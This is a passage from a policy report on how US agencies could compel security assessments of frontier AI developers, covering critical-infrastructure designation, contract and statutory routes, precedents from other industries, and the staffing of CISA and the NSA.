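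Any combined team would have to decide who sees the results. The NSA could write the attack scenarios and lend a few specialists, while CISA ran the test and kept the report. This would reassure the lab's foreign customers, but the NSA would struggle to design a better second test without knowing how the first went. A reasonable compromise would be to let named NSA specialists read the report at CISA's offices and to forbid them in writing from passing it to the NSA's intelligence analysts. The lab would still have to take the government's word that the specialists had complied.

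## Would naming frontier AI critical infrastructure give agencies the right to inspect?

Naming frontier AI critical infrastructure would not, by itself, let any US agency enter or test a developer's systems. Agencies would offer developers more help, and developers might have to report break-ins. Agencies that inspect critical infrastructure rely on separate laws, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

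### How designation works

The Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Later laws and policies often use this definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

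The definition fits sabotage better than theft, because copying a lab's weights doesn't incapacitate its service. A president could reasonably reply that the thief might use the model against hospitals or power grids. But the usual remedies do little to prevent copying. Federal policy has increasingly favoured spare capacity, so that losing any one part of a system matters less. Spare copies of the weights would help a lab recover from an attack, but they would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

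Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has a lead agency, formally called a "sector risk management agency", which contributes knowledge of the industry and runs programmes with its companies. CISA coordinates the system and leads half of the sectors.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
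| Defense Department | Defence industrial base |
| Energy Department | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture and Health Departments | Food and agriculture |
| Health Department | Healthcare and public health |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and the Transportation Department | Transport |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water |

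CISA also keeps a non-public list of "Systemically Important Entities", the organisations whose failure would do the most damage. The government uses the list to set priorities, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, so a lab on it might get help sooner but would not have to allow inspections. A 2013 executive order created an earlier list that excluded commercial IT products and consumer IT services, so a chatbot would probably not have qualified.

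### What has become of NSM-22

The current system comes from National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed on 30 April 2024 to replace a 2013 directive. No published order appears to have rescinded it, so it is probably still in force, but the Trump administration has changed much of what surrounds it.

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the council that had let companies and officials discuss infrastructure confidentially. Days later Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure policy and told agencies to shift more responsibility to the states. MeriTalk's *Trump 'National Resilience Strategy' Pushing Risk Management to States* reports that he also wanted a National Risk Register to measure threats to infrastructure. A year later, the Congressional Research Service said the policy documents implementing the order were still not available.

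Two White House documents from June 2026 did not settle the matter. NSPM-12 rescinded two older directives on national security systems but not NSM-22. The *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for simpler governance across infrastructure sectors and fewer "redundant advisory bodies", but mentions neither NSM-22 nor a sector for AI. That month, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still described NSM-22 as the governing framework.

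In July the department replaced the closed council with a new body called ANCHOR-CI. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, CISA manages it and appoints its members, and important meetings are exempt from public transparency laws. Labs could therefore discuss their weaknesses privately with officials if CISA invited them.

### Are developers already in a sector?

Frontier developers probably already belong to the information technology sector, because they make software and sell computing services. A company belongs to a sector because of what it does and needs no certificate, but the boundaries are vague. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* warns that sector definitions are inconsistent and overlap, which leaves some companies unsure whether they will have to report incidents.

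Data centres are harder to classify. The American Security Project, a think tank, says the industry has no critical infrastructure designation, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to it or leading the response to an attack. That criticism is fair for the industry as a whole, but an individual site may still fall under the information technology or communications sector through the company that runs it.

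Official statements suggest different answers on whether AI counts as critical infrastructure. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 names data centres among the critical infrastructure to "identify, prioritize, and harden", according to Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. But a government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), lists AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". That statement was about upgrading encryption, so the separate listing may not have been meant as a legal distinction.

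### What a lab would gain, and what it would owe

If the president designated AI, or officials confirmed that labs were already in a sector, the labs could expect four things:

- **Priority for help.** CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and access to federal monitoring systems, often free. CISA can already help any lab that asks, so the main gain would be a better place in the queue. CISA's October strategy makes that place more valuable, because the agency plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.
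- **Threat intelligence.** The lead agency would have a clearer reason to pass on warnings about foreign hackers, and intelligence agencies would have a clearer reason to study threats to the sector.
- **Protected information.** Under a law of 2002, the government can keep security information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure out of public records, and restrict its use in civil lawsuits. This would ease a lab's fear that a damning assessment might end up in court, though it would help less in a criminal trial.
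- **Incident reports.** The rule that CISA is finishing under the 2022 reporting act will apply to companies in the critical infrastructure sectors.

The reporting duty could be a reason not to create a separate AI sector. The 2022 act defines its sectors by reference to the 2013 directive that NSM-22 replaced, so a lab in a new seventeenth sector might argue that the act doesn't cover it. A lab in the information technology sector would have a much weaker argument. The final rule may be narrower than the draft, since CISA (2026) held extra public meetings on refining the rule's scope and burden.

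None of these benefits includes a right to enter a building, demand a security plan or test a network by attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes a shift in NSM-22 from purely voluntary measures towards regulation. But a presidential memorandum can only direct agencies to use powers they already have, so an agency that lacks the power to inspect doesn't gain it by becoming a sector's lead.

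### Elections, pipelines and chemical plants

Three older cases show how little depends on the designation and how much depends on other laws.

Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election. Several state officials objected because they feared a federal takeover. Johnson assured them that states would keep control and that federal help would remain voluntary. States got priority for scans and security reviews, and later a centre for sharing warnings, but they could decline the help. The designation gave the department no power to test a state's voting systems or inspect the companies that make voting machines. The federal government could also easily withdraw its help, and CISA stopped funding the centre in 2025.

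Pipelines were part of the transport sector of US critical infrastructure for years before they faced binding cybersecurity rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published voluntary guidelines and offered security reviews. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the East Coast, had postponed its review. In May 2021, criminals broke into Colonial's network, and the company shut the pipeline down for several days.

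The TSA could respond quickly because Congress had made it responsible for security in all forms of transport in 2001 and let it issue emergency orders without the usual public consultation. Within weeks of the attack, it required operators of the most important pipelines to report incidents to CISA and check their defences against TSA guidelines. A second order, in July, required specific protections. After operators complained that the details didn't suit their equipment, the TSA switched in 2022 to setting the outcomes operators had to achieve. Operators had to get a security plan approved and regularly test their own defences, and TSA staff could inspect their work. The sector's designation didn't change after the attack, but the TSA became willing to use a power it already had. No agency has a comparable power over AI labs.

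Chemical plants come closest to what supporters of compulsory assessment want. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at high-risk plants, because terrorists might steal chemicals or release them. The programme worked in four steps:

1. A site with more than a set amount of a listed chemical reported it to the department.
2. The department decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers.
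3. The site wrote a security plan to meet the department's standards for matters such as access control, staff vetting and cybersecurity.
4. Inspectors checked the site against its plan. The department could fine a company that refused to comply, and could eventually order the site to close.

The statute expired in July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, and the chemical industry's main trade group wanted the programme renewed, but Rand Paul, the senator now holding up the information-sharing law, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA had to stop its inspections and could offer only voluntary advice, even though chemicals remained a designated sector.

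Experience in the water sector suggests that agencies can't easily make up for a missing law by reinterpreting an old one. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of public water systems, saying that existing drinking water law required them to. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the instruction, and the EPA withdrew it that October. CISA would be in a weaker position if it tried to inspect AI labs based on a memorandum, because the EPA was already the water sector's lead agency and had regulated drinking water for decades.

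### Who wants AI designated

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the fullest case for a new sector. The advocacy group also wants compulsory audits. The paper uses CISA's four-part test for new sectors. The sector must perform a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate, and coordination must bring a real benefit.

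The group argues that frontier AI qualifies as critical infrastructure. Government, banks and the armed forces increasingly depend on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. The group also says that poisoned training data, stolen weights and distillation are threats that other sectors don't face.

Supporters of making AI a critical infrastructure sector have to explain why it should get a sector when other industries didn't. Advocates for space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) had sought sectors of their own, but Biden created neither in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that both industries already had regulators, whereas no authority oversees AI's risks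 at a comparable scale.

That reply is convincing for model developers but less so for the sector the group proposes, which also includes chip design and manufacturing, data centres, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Many companies in these businesses already belong to the information technology or manufacturing sectors. The group's evidence that AI is spreading into every industry also resembles the reason officials gave for refusing to make space a sector. A sector limited to the few companies that train frontier models would be easier to define.

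The Cipher Brief's article and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called in 2025 for a critical infrastructure sector for AI. A September 2026 commentary, SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, also supports one, provided it doesn't become a "regulatory hammer" that slows the use of AI. It calls for designation to bring resources and shared expectations about recovering from attacks. Some supporters therefore favour designation partly because they expect it to involve little regulation, so they may not support inspections.

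Public critics have mostly doubted that a new sector would work well, rather than opposing the idea outright. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that he expects the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within existing sectors. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA, while the Commerce and Treasury Departments have had more influence over AI policy under Trump. Hayden says the attempt to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner". He also notes that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which would avoid much of the dispute.

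Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, also expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be designated critical infrastructure. But he worries that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so a new one might copy an arrangement that doesn't work reliably.

The administration has not publicly accepted or rejected an AI sector. It wants simpler governance, which makes a seventeenth sector less likely, and in its cyber strategy it promises lighter regulation while also calling for better protected data centres. Adding a few labs to the information technology sector would fit those aims better, but it would not make the labs accept a test.

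### The law Congress would have to write

A statute could require security assessments whether or not AI became a separate critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which accepts that the president can't do everything alone, suggests that Congress direct CISA to set up a task force. The task force would audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centres and develop enforceable standards with companies. The proposal doesn't specify whether an operator could refuse an audit, and audits of data centres wouldn't cover a lab's office software.

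To give an agency a dependable right to assess frontier developers, Congress would have to settle at least five things.

The chemical programme published the quantities of listed chemicals that triggered reporting, so a company could work out whether it had to report. The NSA's secret threshold for "covered" models would not let AI developers do the same. A public test, such as the computing power used in training, would be clearer, but any fixed number would soon be out of date as developers became more efficient.

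Chemical inspectors compared a site with its written plan, and pipeline operators largely test their own defences. Neither involves a government red team breaking into a live network, which Congress would have to authorise explicitly. Congress would also have to set rules for access to customers' messages and suppliers' machines, because a lab's consent doesn't cover them.

The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business won't let them in. They can get one without suspecting a particular violation if the inspection follows a neutral plan. A similar warrant would let an agency inspect an AI lab that showed no sign of a break-in.

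Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from rejecting a chemical plant's security plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. The department had to judge whether the plan as a whole met the security standard. The same approach would suit AI labs, since the best defences change quickly and a fixed checklist might soon be out of date. The agency would still need the power to order a lab to fix weaknesses and to fine it if it didn't.

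An expiry date on the inspection power makes Congress review whether inspections are worth their cost, but the chemical programme ended because one senator objected when it was due for renewal. Congress could instead require a review every few years and keep the power in force until it votes to end the inspections.

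## How else could a security assessment be made compulsory?

The US government could require a security assessment in its contracts, make an assessment a condition of a benefit that developers want, or pass a law requiring one of every frontier developer. Only a law would reliably cover a developer that wants nothing from the government.

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest comparison of these routes. It looks at how other American industries got companies to adopt security standards that the market hadn't led them to adopt. The researchers reviewed academic, government and industry literature and studied seven regimes by their own count, though their list of cases has eight. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI lab at the time. They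 had too little public data to say which regimes make companies most secure, so their lessons are mainly about getting companies to comply.

### What other industries' rules have taught

| Regime | Who runs it | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (expired in 2023) | CISA | Sites could choose how to meet 18 security goals, but officials left the cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over a decade |
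| Electricity grid | An industry body and a federal regulator | Some companies didn't fully follow voluntary standards, so Congress allowed penalties in 2005 |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody can run a plant without a licence, so no operator can opt out |
| Classified contracts | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Detailed rules are easier to follow, but a company can avoid them by giving up the work |
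| Defence contractors' unclassified data | Defense Department | Contractors who vouched for themselves often lacked basic protections |
| Cloud services for federal agencies (FedRAMP) | General Services Administration | Approvals took so long that some agencies used unapproved services |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Health Department | The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while incidents rose |
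| Payment cards | An industry council | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies got certificates |

The clearest lesson is that somebody other than the company has to check its security. The Health Department at first relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample without waiting for complaints, it found widespread failures. The Pentagon had the same experience in 2019, when auditors found contractors that did not use multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

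Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a deadline to fix its faults and punished only serious, repeated or wilful failures. The threat of penalties still mattered, as the electricity industry's own body recognised when it asked Congress for power to penalise its members.

Mitch and colleagues outline four options for frontier AI:

- a law that imposes security standards on developers of high-risk models
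- an authorisation that developers need before federal agencies can use their models
- a certificate from an industry consortium, which developers could join or ignore
- voluntary cooperation, including access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

The researchers rate the law highest for security and compliance and worst for the burden on industry, though these ratings are their judgements rather than measurements. Voluntary cooperation closely resembles what NSPM-11 already offers, and a consortium could punish a member only by withdrawing its certificate and publicising the failure. So only the law and the federal authorisation could compel companies to undergo an assessment, and the authorisation works only on companies that want federal business.

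### Federal contracts

A company needs a facility clearance to handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs the process. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and DCSA checks whether foreigners own or influence it. The company's senior managers need personal clearances, and it must appoint a security officer, run a programme against insider threats and follow detailed rules on storing classified information. DCSA inspects the company and can withdraw the clearance, which ends its classified work.

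These government inspections have real consequences, but they are meant to protect the government's secrets. A developer's commercial weights aren't classified, so DCSA has no reason to inspect the cluster where the company trains them.

DCSA may soon learn more about companies without clearances. In May 2026, the Pentagon proposed a rule that would require contractors and subcontractors with contracts above $5 million to declare foreign ownership and influence, and to report relevant changes within three business days. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the rule would generally exempt commercial products and services, though a senior official could still demand disclosure for some sensitive ones. An investor's stake is relevant to espionage, but disclosing it would not show whether a lab's network is secure.

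**The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)** covers sensitive but unclassified information. Its second level, which applies to many contractors, requires 110 protections from a NIST standard. National Law Review reports that contracting officers check a company's status before awarding a contract, and that a company with a few remaining faults can get conditional status for up to 180 days while it fixes them.

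After the 2019 audits, the Pentagon decided that many contractors would need an outside assessor. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* reports that the Pentagon has since suspended the phased move to compulsory outside assessments, but Elevate sells compliance services and is not an official source. If the report is correct, many contractors are again attesting to their own security, although the government can still sue a company that gives a false account.

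Like facility clearance, CMMC might not cover a lab's main training cluster, because it applies only to systems that handle the Pentagon's information and the cluster may handle none.

**Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act** could cover the commercial systems that both programmes miss. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI that the department acquires, and then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The law covers a system's source code and the data used to develop it, as well as the weights and "details of any methods and algorithms" that a foreign intelligence service would want. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

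If the Pentagon buys a model that the developer also sells to the public, both customers are using much the same weights and the same training methods. On a natural reading, the developer would have to protect them wherever it keeps them, including on its commercial systems. But the reading is open to dispute:

- The department may only rent access to a model through the internet, and a developer could argue that the department hasn't "acquired" it.
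- The developer's next model isn't covered until the department acquires it, although an unreleased model may be the one a spy most wants.
- The rules must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and task, which gives a developer grounds to keep the rest of its network out.

The law also requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It contains no separate right of entry, but it says the framework should extend existing programmes such as CMMC, so the framework could bring in outside assessors if CMMC still uses them.

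The section sets no deadline for the framework and calls only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Elevate, writing after that date, says there is still no implementation deadline. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 defence act and became final only in autumn 2025. Section 1533 of the same 2026 act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write an assessment framework for AI models, including security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025).

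### Which developers have these contracts?

Most of the leading developers supply the Pentagon, with the important exception of Anthropic. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements of May 2026 included SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop.

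Even a developer that sells to the government can keep its training systems outside federal security requirements. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies have used OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services. The cloud company meets the requirements for the service, and the developer doesn't have to apply all of them to the systems it used to build the model.

A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has the same gap. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers language models that receive or produce government data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that it excludes certain internal contractor systems that the government will neither receive nor access. This exclusion would often apply to a training cluster.

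Mitch and colleagues' authorisation scheme would close much of this gap. The White House budget office would extend FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services, to the developers of models that agencies use. A developer would write a security plan and hire an accredited assessor to test its defences. A developer that passed would get an authorisation lasting, say, two years, and officials could suspend or revoke it.

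The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data. Personnel records would require roughly SL1 to SL3 on RAND's scale, and Secret and Top Secret material would require SL5. The SL5 requirement may be unworkable for now, because RAND's earlier study judged that level infeasible for a model that interacts with the internet. The government can run its own copy on an isolated network, but the developer still has to protect the original. If no developer could meet the requirement, the intelligence agencies would have no model to buy, so officials would probably grant exceptions.

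A less demanding bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, S. 5601, would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights, and recertify that information at least every 90 days. The duty would apply to the company rather than to a particular system, which avoids arguments about which servers are covered. But suppliers would be describing their own security, and the 2019 audits showed that such self-reports can be unreliable.

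### Conditions on benefits

The government can also make security a condition of benefits other than contracts. For example, the Institute for Progress has proposed zones that would offer faster permits and power connections in return for security. There have been a few attempts to attach similar conditions to federal land and exports.

President Biden signed an order in January 2025 to lease federal land for AI data centres. Companies leasing the land would have had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that expressly covered model weights. President Trump revoked the order that July, so nobody found out whether companies would accept the terms. The government, as landlord, can write a right of inspection into a lease without a new law, but each lease covers only one site.

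A Commerce Department export rule, also from January 2025, set security conditions for companies that wanted broad permission to put advanced chips in data centres abroad. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export conditions are suited to developers building data centres in places such as the Gulf or Asia, but they do little to protect model weights that stay in the United States.

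A legislature could also offer protection from lawsuits. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against some claims over data breaches. A federal version could protect developers that pass a government assessment. It would cost taxpayers little, but developers would value it only if they feared being sued. They may have less reason to fear lawsuits over a stolen model than over a stolen customer database, where the customers are obvious plaintiffs, because nobody may ever be able to show that the stolen model harmed them.

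Biden's land order and the export rule both lasted only months. A company planning a data centre for ten years has little reason to build expensive defences for a benefit that the next president might withdraw, unless the terms are in a binding contract.

### A law with standards, inspections and penalties

Mitch and colleagues describe in some detail how a compulsory regime might work. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator inside the Commerce Department, with a five-member board that the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. It would then deal with a developer as follows:

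1. The developer registers its model and reports how much computing power it used in training.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a tier. The top tier starts above 10^26 computing operations.
3. A top-tier developer examines its own weaknesses and writes a security plan. Some requirements would specify exact measures, and others would set a goal, such as preventing a capable state from copying the weights.
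4. The regulator reviews the plan, visits the sites, and interviews security staff and executives.
5. Government testers, possibly from the NSA or CISA, try to break in.
6. The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and sends a summary of its security every quarter.

A developer that failed the assessment would get a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a critical fault. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst violations would begin at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day. The researchers suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. A developer that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model before its rivals might choose to pay. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would therefore matter more than the fines. Congress could create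 that power despite the no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409.

The tiers need some work, partly because a fixed computing threshold dates quickly. Developers in the lowest tier, below 10^23 operations, could certify their own compliance, but they would still have to meet baseline standards that the researchers suggest could match SL3. The limited evidence suggests that many frontier developers haven't reached that level. It would make more sense to exempt the developers of such small models altogether.

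**State laws** already compel some disclosure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't require outsiders to test those defences. Where a state does require an outside audit, its value for security depends on the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find broken promises, but those promises may have been too weak to stop a spy even if kept.

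States also lack the classified knowledge needed to set a test at SL4 or SL5, and their laws may not survive federal challenges. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation. California has since added a certification framework, but only for AI vendors that sell to the state.

### A developer that sells nothing to the government

Suppose a developer sells only to private customers, trains its models on private land with its own power supply, and keeps its weights in the United States.

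| | Federal contracts | Conditions on benefits | A federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Government suppliers | Companies that want the benefit | Every developer above the threshold |
| Which systems? | Often only those with government data; section 1513 could reach further | Usually one site, or exports | Whatever Congress specifies |
| How fast? | Weeks for a simple clause, about six years for CMMC | Months, if an agency already controls the benefit | Slow; probably years including the detailed rules |
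| Who pays? | Suppliers at first, then partly the government through higher prices | The government gives up money or other advantages; the company pays for security | Mainly developers, plus the cost of a regulator |
| How could a developer escape? | Decline the work, or sell through a cloud company | Do without the benefit | Stay below the threshold, or move abroad |
| Does it reach the developer in this example? | No | No, unless it later wants the benefit | Yes |

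Contracts might still influence this developer indirectly. Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon's AI requirements may become a standard for the wider market, and a bank could reasonably ask why its supplier doesn't meet them. The same could happen with voluntary schemes, which Ropes & Gray says tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins. But customers care mainly about their own data, so a bank has little reason to pay more to stop a foreign military from copying the model.

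A law is therefore the only dependable way to reach this developer, but a standalone bill may take a long time to pass. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill. Section 1513 was passed this way. A broader inspection power would be harder to attach to that bill because it would cover companies with no connection to defence.

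### Objections to compulsion

The most common complaint about detailed security rules is that they reward companies for completing forms. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished it. Industry figures also called such rules too rigid. The usual response is to set a goal and let the company decide how to reach it, but an inspector must then judge whether an unusual defence is good enough. A security manager who worked under the rules for classified contracts preferred exact instructions because they left less to argue about.

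For an AI lab, it seems best to combine exact rules for basics such as login security with goals for defences against states. A break-in attempt also protects well against box-ticking, since a company can't pass it with paperwork. Without such attempts, box-ticking is a serious objection.

In defence contracting, start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers and officials that the clearance and cybersecurity rules kept them out of the market, and some gave up defence work. Officials responded with free advice and training. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources. But a small company with a very valuable model is just as attractive to a thief as a large one, and probably easier to steal from. A sensible exemption would therefore cover only developers whose models aren't near the frontier. A small developer at the frontier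 would need financial or technical help rather than a weaker standard.

The hardest objection to answer is that officials could use security findings against a company they dislike for other reasons. The Pentagon has already put other policies into its AI contracts. In October 2026 it issued contract language on "unbiased AI" that may give suppliers 15 business days to respond to a notice about a disputed output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A failed security assessment would be a more respectable reason for ending a contract than a dispute over military use, and outsiders would struggle to tell which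 was the real reason, especially if the findings were classified.

Several features of Mitch and colleagues' proposed law would make such abuse harder. The regulator would write its rules with public comment, give a company time to correct faults, and leave major enforcement decisions to the Senate-confirmed board. The researchers' industry scheme includes a neutral panel for disputes between developers and auditors. A government scheme could copy this panel, using members with security clearances to examine secret evidence. These measures would not fully protect a company from a determined president who had appointed the whole board, so a right to challenge the findings in court would also be important.

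Contracts are an especially poor way to set security terms for a developer in a political dispute. The Pentagon gave up much of its ability to set such terms for Anthropic when it left the company out of its May agreements, although Anthropic's weights were no less attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

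## Do the US agencies have the people and skills?

The US agencies could probably test one or two frontier developers a year at CISA's usual level, but they don't appear to have a team that could test every developer against state-level methods. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025, though it is now hiring again. The size of the NSA's cybersecurity workforce is classified, and CAISI is tiny.

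| Agency | Staff | Money | How reliable are the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 2,389 in December 2025, down from about 3,300 that January; probably 2,200 to 2,400 in late 2026 | $2.49 billion requested for fiscal 2027, about $385 million less than the year before | The budget is official, but the current headcount is an estimate |
| NSA | Somewhere between 30,000 and 39,000 in the whole agency; cybersecurity staff unknown | Classified | Press reports and a state government fact sheet |
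| CAISI | Less than a third of the UK AI Security Institute's | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus a loan worth about $5 million a year | The budget is official, but the staff comparison comes from the press |

### CISA is shrinking and hiring at once

CISA had 2,389 employees in December 2025, its last published headcount, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. More people left during a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in early 2026. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Congress that six highly technical specialists had resigned in one day (MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*).

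In November, Representative James Walkinshaw asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, how many people CISA had, and Mullin could not give a number. Walkinshaw put the number at roughly 2,200, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). His figure may be out of date, because an anonymous employee gave Cybersecurity Dive the same one in 2025 and the December count was higher.

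The administration changed course in June 2026, when Andersen announced a plan to hire 329 people and Mullin spoke of hiring about 600. By September, around 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). On 25 November, the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 staff and would hire over 400 more. It didn't say how far this would raise the total, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

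The fiscal 2027 budget request would leave CISA with enough positions for the 400 planned recruits. It would abolish 867 positions, but many of those are empty, and the 2,865 left would be several hundred more than CISA has people. Funding could be a tighter limit, since AFCEA reports that the request covers only 2,528 full-time equivalents. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that the net loss after transfers is about half the $700 million reported in some headlines, which counts every programme cut.

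For AI labs, the most important cuts are to testing. The request would take $19.3 million from CISA's assessments of critical infrastructure organisations, which could mean 240 fewer penetration tests, a reduction of about 60%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This implies a fall from about 400 tests a year to about 160. It would also cut the 223 positions of the expired chemical programme, whose inspectors did much the same work that a compulsory scheme for AI labs would need.

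It is unclear how much of CISA's red team is left. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the cuts included some red-team members who were still in their probationary period. The Next Web's *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* says the red team "has been dissolved". That is probably an exaggeration, since CISA published new red-team results in August 2026, though the tests may have taken place earlier.

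### The NSA's numbers are mostly secret

The NSA had lost around 2,000 people by December 2025, according to three unnamed sources in Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* (2025). The agency declined to comment. The article's only government figure for the NSA's total workforce is 39,000, from a fact sheet by the state of Maryland, where the agency is based. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* says the NSA was ordered to cut 8% of its civilian staff, or 1,500 to 2,000 positions, which implies between 19,000 and 25,000 civilians. The cuts could affect both defensive and offensive cyber staff, but no public figure shows how many of either left.

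The people best able to imitate a foreign intelligence service probably work in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking unit. General Joshua Rudd, the agency's director since March 2026, has revived the unit, and it was due a large budget increase in October, according to a Washington Post report carried in Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). Under Rudd's reorganisation, the unit will answer to the director for global intelligence, while a different director runs cybersecurity. The cybersecurity director would therefore have to borrow hackers from the intelligence director to test a lab.

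A former official told the Post that the NSA was "begging" people to come back, especially leaders. The NSA may also be short of the lawyers it would need to negotiate a test of a lab's network. It stopped recruiting law graduates for its honours programme in 2025, and a former official thought rebuilding the programme could take two to five years (Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025)).

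### CAISI has little money and no permanent head

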